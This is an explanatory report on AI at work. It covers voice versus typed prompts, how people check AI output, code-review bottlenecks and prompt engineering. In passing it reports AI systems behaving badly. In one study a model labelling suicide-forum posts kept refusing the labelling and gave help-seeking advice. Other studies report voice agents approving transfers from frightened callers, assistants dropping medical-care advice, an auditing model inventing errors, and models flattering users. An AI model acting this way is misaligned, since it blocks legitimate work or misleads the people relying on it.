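Typed prompts worked better than spoken ones whenever the model had to produce text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the stronger of the two models, spoken instructions lowered the average score for translating a text from 81 to 71, but lowered the score for summarising one by only a point. When the model had to answer in speech, typed and spoken prompts did about equally well. Speaking lowered scores more in some languages than in others. Dutch speakers got much lower scores in both transcription and translation, even though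 a separate program could transcribe most of their words correctly. Casually phrased prompts also tended to do worse, whether typed or spoken.

A live system could use the speaker's tone, which a transcript omits, but so far the leading systems seem not to. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four of them on calls where the words and the voice conflicted. The systems approved bank transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices, and signed up callers whose agreement was plainly sarcastic. Workers therefore have to say explicitly when they are joking or urgently need something.

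### Judging a reply by ear

Spoken replies are often much shorter than written ones. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same 120-word account of an injury during a quarrel, both as text and as recordings by ten speakers. They collected 30 replies from each assistant in each form and checked whether each reply told the person to get medical care.

| Assistant | Median words, text | Median words, voice | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice |
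|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 | 76 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 | 44 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 | 113 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 | 42 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Short spoken replies save listeners time. At 150 words a minute, Gemini's typical written answer would take nearly three minutes to listen to. But the shorter replies sometimes left out the advice to see a doctor, and GPT omitted it from nine replies even though its spoken answers were about as long as its written ones. These results come from a single emotional scenario, far from office work. A clerk who asks aloud whether the refund policy covers a case might hear the rule without the exception, and should ask for the exceptions or read the policy.

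A listener also can't skim a reply or glance back at a figure while comparing it with the payment record. Checking the reply is easier on a screen, even when the worker spoke the request.

People may also trust a spoken answer more than they should. Jabra's *Beyond the keyboard* describes a 2025 study of 171 knowledge workers, which the company ran with the London School of Economics (LSE). Jabra makes headsets, so it stands to gain if offices switch to speech. Participants trusted the AI 33% more when they used voice than when they used text. Yet those who preferred voice scored 5.5 out of 10 on certain tasks, against 6.9 for typing, so better results do not seem to explain the higher trust. Jabra attributes the lower scores to accuracy problems and the difficulty of expressing thoughts clearly aloud.

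Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the LSE, argues in the school's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) that people respond to a humanlike voice partly as they would to a person, even when they know it belongs to a machine. The more natural the voice sounds, the more they overestimate what the system can do.

### Dictation in the office

Despite these drawbacks, dictation spread through technology companies in 2026. According to Digital Today, a Wall Street Journal report in May described engineers at Ramp, a business credit card company, wearing gaming headsets to talk to their AI assistants. One investor compared visiting an AI start-up to entering a high-end call centre, according to Il Post's *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that Wispr Flow, a dictation app, has 2.5 million downloads and users at 270 Fortune 500 companies. It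 adds that the habit took hold earlier in China, where one keyboard app recognises more than 200 dialects.

Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026) reported that 150 million people a week used ChatGPT's voice mode in July. That figure includes use outside work and does not measure what share of office workers dictate their prompts.

Noise is the most obvious problem. The Week's *The changing sounds of the office* describes an emerging etiquette in which people keep their voices low and wear headphones to block out their neighbours. Companies now sell earbuds that can pick up a whisper, and even a mask to talk into.

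Privacy is harder to fix. A clerk who dictates a complaint may read a customer's name and payment details to the whole room, and the recording may go to another company's servers. Participants in Jabra's study worried about both, and about looking foolish. One said speaking in an open-plan office made them more conscious of what they were saying. Colleagues can also overhear half-formed requests that would have been private if typed.

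People with unfamiliar accents also face more errors. Seventeen of the Auckland students cited not being a native English speaker as a reason to type, and 15 of them doubted that the software would understand their accent. The effect depends heavily on the product. In Ray and colleagues' tests, varied accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 38% but barely lowered that of Google's. An employer choosing a dictation tool should therefore test it with the people who will use it.

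Speech offers more to workers who find typing slow or painful. Someone who types ten words a minute needs 12 minutes for the 120-word prompt and saves about 11 by saying it. In *Husband Alarmed as Wife Starts Whispering Quietly to Her Computer*, Landymore calls dictation a godsend for accessibility, and Riegel and colleagues cite a study in which a voice-controlled programming assistant reduced reported typing fatigue. Speech also lets people work while their hands are busy. But the software may not understand people with speech impairments, so an office that moved entirely to voice would shut out some workers.

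### Will voice replace typing by 2028?

Jabra predicts that voice will be a primary way of using generative AI "in many work scenarios" by 2028. In *Gen Alpha won't ever have to write an email*, Royle (2025) reported a stronger version of this prediction, that voice will become the default way of working.

The forecast is based on one result, that 14% of the 171 participants preferred speaking to typing. Jabra compares this with a standard model of how new technologies spread, in which the first 2.5% of people to adopt are "innovators" and the next 13.5% are "early adopters". Jabra concludes that voice has just passed the 13.5% threshold, beyond which adoption usually accelerates. But the two groups add up to 16%, so under this model voice has not yet reached that point.

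A bigger problem is that the 14% measures what people liked in a study, not how many use voice at work. A single measurement also cannot show how fast use is growing, so Jabra bases its growth rate on smartphones and Netflix, both of which succeeded. Many products reached a seventh of their potential users and then stalled. Jabra concedes that the model doesn't guarantee mass adoption, but still calls voice "an inevitability".

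Even the Netflix comparison doesn't support the forecast very well. Jabra's figures show that Netflix had 12 million subscribers in 2009, or about 12% of US households with a television, and 30 million in 2012, which was still less than a third of households. If voice grew at the same pace, most workers would still prefer typing in 2028.

Fabrice Cavarretta, a management professor whom Royle interviewed, expects a more limited change, in which people increasingly speak their messages but software turns them into text, because reading is faster than listening and written messages are easier to search. His prediction fits the evidence on prompts better than the prediction that keyboards will disappear, since workers would still have a transcript to correct and a reply to read.

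## How well do people judge what the system gives back?

However the clerk makes the request, someone has to decide whether the draft can go out. This takes several skills, and people can be good at one and poor at another. The clerk needs to know what a good refund letter contains, and to notice that the draft gives the refund as £84 when the payment record shows £48. They need to decide how carefully to check the letter, because a two-line acknowledgement matters less than a letter that admits fault. If the draft is bad, they have to choose whether to correct it, change the prompt or write the letter by hand.

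Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. A colleague who misunderstood a refund policy would often write a muddled letter about it, which could alert a supervisor to the mistake. A model's letter reads just as smoothly when it misstates the policy, so the supervisor has to check it against the policy.

How long checking takes depends on what the output can be compared with. The clerk can match a refund against the payment record in seconds. A programmer can run the code, and a spreadsheet can redo a sum. But if the clerk's manager asks a model how to reduce complaints next year, no record contains the right answer, and the manager may not learn for months whether the advice was good. The break-even calculation includes checking time, so handing over a task is more likely to be worthwhile when the output is quick to check.

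*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI tools at work at least weekly. Of these, 125 described checking an output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran without errors or a text met a client's list of requirements, and 77 described more subjective checks. One person in social care had to consider whether a suggestion would work for an employer without the money or equipment for it.

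### Consultants who got the wrong answer

The best-known experiment on this is reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on how to prompt it.

Some of the consultants did 18 small product-launch tasks that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

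The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss this. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. About 70% did with GPT-4, and about 60% did with GPT-4 and the prompting guidance.

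Most of these consultants could have done the task without AI, so a lack of ability does not fully explain the AI users' mistakes. Graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued even when the recommended brand was wrong, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have been misled too.

The guidance on prompting did not help people spot the error. It may have made them more willing to trust the model, but with roughly 125 people in each group, the ten-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Newer models would probably solve this task, but the experiment still shows what capable people do when a model is wrong and nothing in its answer indicates the error.

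### How many errors do people catch?

In more recent experiments, researchers plant errors in AI output and count how many of them people find. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. Experts scored how far they agreed with each of its ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They did better when the AI reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it overlooked something that was (40%).

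Suppose the clerk's supervisor checks letters with the same accuracy, and one draft in ten is wrong. Out of 100 drafts, the supervisor rejects four or five of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 correct ones. The share of wrong letters among those sent out falls from 10% to about 6.5%, and two out of three rejected drafts are correct.

Some people accept good and bad suggestions at similar rates. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and one group saw the model's two most likely answers. That group adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time, because the questions were hard. Rejecting a draft helps only if the person, or another attempt by the model,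 can produce something better.

Sometimes the right response is to admit that you don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in text online, so the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

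The results below come from their fourth experiment, with 843 people. Some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of these payments before every question.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
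| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. When offered financial incentives, they consulted the AI a little less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In another experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results.

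These experiments measure how people react to bad advice, not how often they get it. A clerk who usually receives good drafts has reason to trust the next one. People may also be more careful at work, where a mistake could bring a complaint to a regulator, a much bigger loss than ten cents. But Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave with a similar result. People who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate and more confident, and paying them for accuracy didn't eliminate the effect.

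People may also fail to notice when a reliable assistant becomes unreliable. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. In the last round, the researchers replaced it with one that gave wrong answers, without telling participants. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20%, but confidence hardly changed.

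### Do people know how well they have done?

To decide how much to check, people need a sense of how likely the work is to be wrong. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates of their own scores with their actual scores. In the larger of two studies, 452 people solved 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test. Of these, 245 had to consult ChatGPT on every problem, and the rest worked alone. The researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

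| | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |

People greatly overestimated how well they had done, by about the same amount with ChatGPT as without it, although usually only the result for ChatGPT users is quoted. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so users judged its help about correctly but remained overconfident. However, in the smaller study, which used an older group of test-takers for comparison, Fernandes and colleagues estimated a greater bias among AI users.

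Taken with the film questions, this suggests that having an AI at hand makes people much more confident, whether or not it helps them. The extra confidence was justified for logic problems with ChatGPT, but not for film trivia.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to which answers to check again. In the smaller study, people with ChatGPT rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 on average when right and 77 when wrong. Checking doesn't seem to have added much, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on the problems, slightly more than the people who used it.

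### Who bothers to check?

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States and found that most knew these tools make mistakes. Many said they checked the output, for example by looking for the same information elsewhere online. However, people may not check as often as they say, and checking doesn't always catch mistakes. The experts who missed more than half of the planted errors in the teaching ratings had also been checking.

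The survey by Lee and colleagues gives a better idea of when workers check AI output. Participants described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI for work, and said they had thought critically on 59% of them. They also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output with about 36% higher odds.

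These correlations are between self-reports. Someone who skipped the checking may later decide that the AI was reliable, which would produce the same pattern. Skipping a check also isn't always a mistake. Fifty-five people said their task was trivial, such as writing a social media post, and the clerk might reasonably say the same of a two-line acknowledgement.

Other reasons are more worrying. Forty-four people said they had no time to check, including a salesperson who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Eleven said checking was not their responsibility. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team.

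"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it. Niederhoffer and colleagues popularised the word in a September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, which drew on a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. In the survey, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each case took up almost two hours of their time.

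The survey shows that many people feel burdened by colleagues' careless use of AI, but it can't show how much of that burden is new. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and people who dislike a report may be quick to blame a chatbot. Offices produced bad reports before 2022 too, and the survey has no figure for how much time those wasted. BetterUp sells services to employers who want their staff to work together better, so it benefits if employers take the problem seriously.

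### When there is more work than reviewers can read

Software companies record who wrote and who reviewed each code change, so their data provide firmer evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed in a month.

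The company reached the target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the workforce had grown as well, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
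| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on about as many pull requests as before, roughly three a month for the typical reviewer. As volume grew, they approved more changes without comment, and more changes went without human review. Based on the shares in the table and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

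Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had not been catching many problems, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. The damage may also not have shown up yet, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, and that may take longer with fewer people reading the code. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a decline, because their measures were rough and short-term and didn't cover defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so other firms should expect smaller gains.

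*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after they started using AI tools. Saved changes to code, called commits, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line, by 140% once developers also had interactive coding agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

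Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. To see how strong that is, take a standard formula for output with this elasticity,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human work it depends on, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A became infinite, output would rise by 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with numbers like these, nearly all the remaining gain has to come from the human side.

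The human side includes review, testing, deciding what to build and finding people who want it, and we can't tell from a gap between commits and releases how much each of these adds to the delay. One study found a doubling and the other a 30% rise, but the two are compatible because a completed pull request comes well before a release. The company that doubled its pull requests may not have doubled what its customers received.

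### Does judging need subject knowledge?

A clerk who doesn't know that a company's refund policy has an exception for business accounts can't notice that a generated letter ignores it. In the survey of knowledge workers, 58 of the 319 described obstacles to inspecting an output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Others could tell that something was wrong but didn't know how to fix it. One participant's colleagues criticised a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, and she wasn't sure how she could have improved it.

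Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy, the general knowledge and skill needed to use AI systems competently and critically, in their first group. People who reported more technical understanding of AI did no better on the logic problems and overestimated their scores slightly more.

Knowing the subject isn't enough either, as the consultants showed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found something similar among teams answering quiz questions with AI advice. Teams with a middling knowledge of the subject used the advice best, while some strong teams ignored correct advice and some weak ones accepted wrong advice. Subject knowledge lets people recognise an error, but they still have to look for one and accept that the AI is sometimes right when they are wrong.

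Beginners who hand their work to a model from the start may never learn enough to judge what it produces. A junior clerk used to learn the refund policy by writing a few hundred letters about it. If a model writes the letters, the clerk may read the policy only when something looks wrong, but has to know the policy already to notice that.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry from interviews with software engineering students who had relied heavily on AI. Some felt ashamed of this reliance, and some came to doubt what they knew when a model was confidently wrong. One student, unable to find a mistake, gave the problem to a second model, which explained it concisely. The code got fixed, but the student said they hadn't been able to work the problem out themselves.

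Interviews can't show that AI caused the lack of knowledge, since students who were already struggling may be more likely to use it. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Fernandes and colleagues cite, gives stronger evidence. Students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT did 48% better than other students on the practice problems but 17% worse in an exam without it. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version designed to give hints instead of answers, which largely avoided the loss. That suggests the harm comes from letting the tool do the exercise. A manager training new clerks could prevent this by having them draft some letters themselves before comparing them with the model's.

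Studies of working programmers disagree on whether experienced people gain more from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, in which the less experienced used AI the most but only the experienced became more productive. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference in the gains between junior and senior engineers. Both studies measured how much code people produced, not whether juniors were learning to judge it. Finding that out would require a study that follows new workers for several years and tests them without AI.

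### A second model, a fixed test or a sample

Software might catch some of the errors that people miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they tended to miss different ones. The remaining seven were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. The clerk's missing refund date is also an omission, and the surest way to catch it is to check each letter against a list of what it must contain.

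Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it's unclear how many came with the 93 real problems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found a similar spread on astrophysics papers. A specialised system caught about 71% of the planted errors, the best single model about 62% and another review tool 41%. Nearly all the systems did worse on subtle errors than on blatant ones.

How well a language model checks documents depends heavily on how many it is given at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to find errors they had planted in documents. It found 50% of them when it read one document at a time, but only 2.8% when it read a large batch. In the large batches it also reported errors that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". A supervisor who pastes in a month of letters and gets back a list of problems should check that each one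 is real.

A second opinion from another AI system can also mislead. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer in the quiz experiment, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time. Two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

A fixed test is better than another model at catching errors that a rule can describe. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) compared a set of automatic tests with a general AI reviewer on 27 defects planted in medical papers. The tests found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean papers, while the AI reviewer found 11. The tests were designed to catch these kinds of defects, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But office work has many errors that tests like these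 can catch. For example, a few lines of code can apply the same check to every letter, confirming that the refund matches the payment record.

Where tests can't cover something, a firm can check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. If a supervisor carefully reads 60 random letters and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. That estimate assumes the supervisor would notice any error. At the 44% catch rate from the teaching experiment, finding no errors in 60 letters rules out only error rates above about 11%. Sampling also doesn't protect customers whose bad letters fall outside the sample, so someone still needs to read every letter that promises a large sum.

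In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand a code change or guide their review, and 25% used it to choose which parts deserved attention. This helps overloaded reviewers as long as the AI, when choosing what they should check, doesn't overlook the same problems it missed when writing the code.

### Will better models make checking harder?

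As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be less obvious. None of the experiments above measured this directly, though the AI reviewers' trouble with subtle errors makes it plausible. People may also check less carefully and miss more errors.

Whether that happens depends on how good the checking was before. If a share e of the drafts contains an error and the reader catches a share c of those, then e(1 − c) of all drafts go out with an error. With e at 10% and c at 44%, that is 5.6%. If a new model halves e and the reader catches none of the errors, 5% go out with an error, which is slightly better. In general, if people catch fewer than half the errors, a model that makes half as many will reduce the errors that go out, even if everyone stops checking.

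The result can be the reverse for a careful reader. If the old model makes errors in 10% of drafts and the reader catches 90% of them, 1% of drafts get through with an error. If the new model makes half as many errors but the reader catches only 70% of them because they are subtler, 1.5% get through. So people who now check well, such as pharmacists and auditors, have the most to lose from subtler mistakes, and a single error in their work can also do the most harm.

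Checking also becomes less rewarding. At a 1% error rate, a reader as accurate as the teaching experts would wrongly reject more than 20 good drafts for every bad one they caught. Few people would keep that up for long. A manager who wanted them to continue would need to give them time for it and treat the errors they catch as part of their output.

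## What does a prompt engineer do?

A clerk who rewords a request to an AI tool until the refund letter looks right is doing prompt engineering in a loose sense. Albert Phelps, an early prompt engineer, used the term this way in the World Economic Forum's *Q&A with Albert Phelps* (2023) when he predicted that "pretty much everyone" would become a prompt engineer at some point. Many people now improve their own prompts, which doesn't require hiring a specialist.

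Some organisations have a specialist who writes prompts for colleagues. In an article for Vanderbilt University, Fields (2026) describes a person or team that takes charge of the prompts and sets good practice for people doing similar tasks, to make their results more consistent. At the energy company, this person might write one refund-letter prompt for forty clerks to use. Each clerk would still read the draft before sending it.

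A developer may also write a prompt that runs inside a product. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) describes these prompts as text stored in a program's code, with placeholders that the program fills in each time it runs. One example has placeholders for a question and a list of Google results, and tells the model to return only the link to a reputable site with the right data. The energy company could build a similar tool to answer routine complaints, with placeholders for the customer's letter, the payment record and the refund policy.

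If that tool sends 5,000 letters a month and 1% are wrong, 50 customers get a wrong letter that no clerk has read. Most of the developer's work is therefore finding out, before release, how often the prompt will fail and on which kinds of letter.

### From a first draft to a working product

The developer starts by deciding what counts as a good letter. The refund has to match the payment record, the letter has to give a date, and it can't promise anything the policy doesn't allow. Code can check the amount, but someone has to judge the tone. The developer also decides which mistakes matter most, since refusing a refund the company owes is worse than an awkward greeting.

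The developer then assembles a test set of perhaps 200 past complaints with replies that an experienced clerk has approved. It should include awkward cases, such as business accounts and customers with two earlier complaints, because a prompt that works on ordinary letters may fail on these. The developer puts some of the complaints aside and doesn't look at them until the prompt is finished.

Testing the chosen prompt on examples that weren't used to choose it gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy, because the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose a developer writes 30 versions of a prompt, each of which would get 80% of letters right in the long run. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of them would score about 88% on 100 examples by luck alone. Versions of the same prompt usually share many mistakes, so the real effect is smaller.

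The first prompt can be a plain description of the task. The developer runs it on all the working examples and sorts the failures into groups, such as missing dates, wrong amounts and ignored exceptions. The groups help show what needs fixing. For instance, wrong amounts might come from a confusing layout in the payment record, which no change to the instructions would correct.

The developer then changes one thing and runs every example again, because a fix for one letter can spoil another. Suppose a new sentence about business accounts fixes eight letters and spoils three. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time, so the developer needs more examples, or a bigger improvement, to be confident that the new version is better.

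Each version of a prompt needs a record. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on a workshop about prompts in software development. Participants suggested recording the goal, the prompt and any system instructions, the model and its version, examples and other context, success criteria and known limitations. Without the model's version, for example, a developer who returns to an old prompt can't tell why it used to work.

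After release, the developer watches for problems that the test set missed by reading a sample of letters and following up customers' replies. When the supplier updates the model, the developer has to run the whole test again. One developer interviewed by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* said that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. Another developer's program expected answers in a certain format and stopped working when a new model used a different one.

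Programmers call this kind of repeated check regression testing. It is harder with a model, which may write two different but equally good letters from the same prompt. De Martino and colleagues therefore treat the amount of variation a team should accept as an open question. A team could run each example several times and set a minimum success rate, higher for refunds than for style.

### Twenty hours on one prompt

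*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, contains the most detailed public record of someone doing this work. Its lead author, who had also written a widely used guide to prompting, spent about 20 hours on a single prompt and logged 47 steps.

The task was to read posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts and detect "entrapment", the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation. Entrapment is an important warning sign of a crisis, and the researchers hoped that software could one day help clinicians notice it. Two trained people had labelled 221 posts. The expert received 121 to work with, and the team kept the other 100 for a final test.

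At first he couldn't get a score, because the model often responded to a post by advising its writer to seek help instead of labeling it. He solved this by switching to another version of GPT-4.

He then measured each prompt by its precision, the share of flagged posts that really showed entrapment, and its recall, the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flagged. The F1 score combines the two:

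F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are some of the results on the posts he was working with.

| Contents of the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Description, project email, "explicit only" rule and one post with reasoning | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
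| The same, without the email | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Description, rule and email pasted twice | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| **The same, with ten posts and reasoning** | **0.38** | **0.86** | **0.53** |
| Twenty posts with reasoning instead of ten | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Best version, with the email pasted once | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Best version, with the names in the email changed | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
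| Best version, without the email | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The first prompt caught every case but raised three false alarms for each one. The expert asked the model to explain why it had flagged one of the wrong posts. He put the explanation into the prompt as an example of what not to conclude, and added a rule to flag only people who explicitly said they felt trapped. He also pasted in a professor's email about the project's aims. Precision went up, but the model now missed two thirds of the cases.

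The biggest improvement came from giving the model ten labelled posts, each with an explanation. To get the explanations, he had the model label each post and asked it why. If the label was wrong, he gave it the right one and asked it to explain that instead. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer, but adding them raised the score from 0.44 to 0.53.

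By then he had accidentally pasted the email in twice. When he removed the second copy, the score fell to 0.45. Replacing the names in the email with random ones to protect privacy had about the same effect. Several reasonable ideas also failed, including pasting in three copies of all the background material, writing "Question" instead of "Q", and averaging the answers from three versions with the examples in a different order.

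Some of these differences may be luck. Running the same prompt again could change the F1 score by as much as 0.04, even with the model's randomness set to zero. The sample was also small. The first prompt caught every case with a precision of 0.25, so at most about 30 of the 121 posts showed entrapment, and the drop in recall from 0.86 to 0.74 after he removed the duplicate email represents at most four posts. He also compared each new idea with the best score so far, and the best of many scores is likely to be a lucky one.

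The team then tried DSPy, a program that searches for good prompts automatically. Over 16 rounds it tried different sets of examples, and its best prompt scored 0.548 on the 100 posts the team had kept back, with a precision of 0.385 and a recall of 0.952. The expert's prompts did much worse on those posts; his score of 0.53 came from the posts he had been working with. Schulhoff and colleagues found that the most successful approach combined the program with some human revision.

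DSPy's prompt used neither the email nor the rule about explicit statements. The prompt engineer had spent hours teaching the model that rule, but it turned out to be a mistake. Clinical experts who read the posts said that people often express entrapment indirectly, so the rule excluded some of the people the model was supposed to find.

F1 was a poor measure for this task too, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, although missing someone at risk may be far worse. A common alternative, F2, gives recall more weight:

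F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

By this measure, the first prompt scores 0.63 and the best 0.69, so the improvement is about a tenth instead of about a third. The version with twenty examples, which the expert had rejected, does as well as the one with ten. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that prompt engineers need regular contact with people who understand the problem. Here, an early conversation with a clinician might have helped more than most of the 47 steps.

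This is one person's work on an unusually difficult task, with a model that is now obsolete. A newer model would probably not need a second copy of an email. But it could still follow a mistaken rule, and a developer who measured success the wrong way would not notice.

### How developers work without a research team

Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had built software containing prompts. Participants had a median of eight and a half years' programming experience and had developed a median of ten such prompts. They described working by trial and error. When a prompt failed, several made changes more or less at random because they could not trace the fault to a particular line.

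Some successful changes to prompts were odd. One developer wanted the model to explain code simply, so he told it to write for a sixth grader. The explanations were too long until he added that sixth graders don't really like reading. Others capitalised words, repeated instructions or included mild threats. Even people who had written dozens of prompts said they couldn't reliably predict what a model would do.

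Many also discovered what they wanted only by looking at outputs. One estimated that he knew 20% of the requirements at the start and learned the rest by observation. A developer who works this way also has to keep updating the test set, or it will measure only what seemed important at first.

Testing ranged from reading a few outputs to running large sets of examples. One developer tried a prompt on three or four cases by hand, then on 50 to 100 once he had a proper set-up. Some developers used a second model to score the results, which saved time but introduced more mistakes. One reported that the scoring model caused about 10% of test failures.

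Developers kept old versions of their prompts in text files, spreadsheets or Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Some still lost track of which version was which. In teams, two changes that each helped on their own could produce bad results together. One developer rushed to submit her changes before a colleague did, so that the colleague would have to sort out any conflict.

The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, and 20 interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 74 software professionals, but it mainly covers a different activity, writing prompts to get help with their own programming. Only 11% regularly reused prompts, and 46% never did. Thirty-four people followed no guidelines for writing prompts, and just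 three followed standards set by their organisation. 68% said they stopped refining a prompt when the output was "good enough".

Villamizar and colleagues see a need to manage prompts more systematically. That makes sense for prompts inside products. But someone who asks a model to fix one bug will read the answer, test the code and probably never need that prompt again, so recording it would waste time. A company should save its effort for prompts that many people use or that run without anyone reading the results.

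### What employers hire people to do

Job advertisements describe duties similar to the cycle above, although they show what an employer wants, not how the person hired will spend the day. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Prompt Engineer* to develop, test and document prompts, support the software for testing them and run experiments. It later advertised a broader job, *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer*, at $320,000 to $405,000 a year. The person hired writes the system prompts for each new Claude model, builds tests of its behaviour, reviews product teams' prompt changes and decides what a change must achieve before release. They also lead the response when a model flatters users or causes a safety incident.

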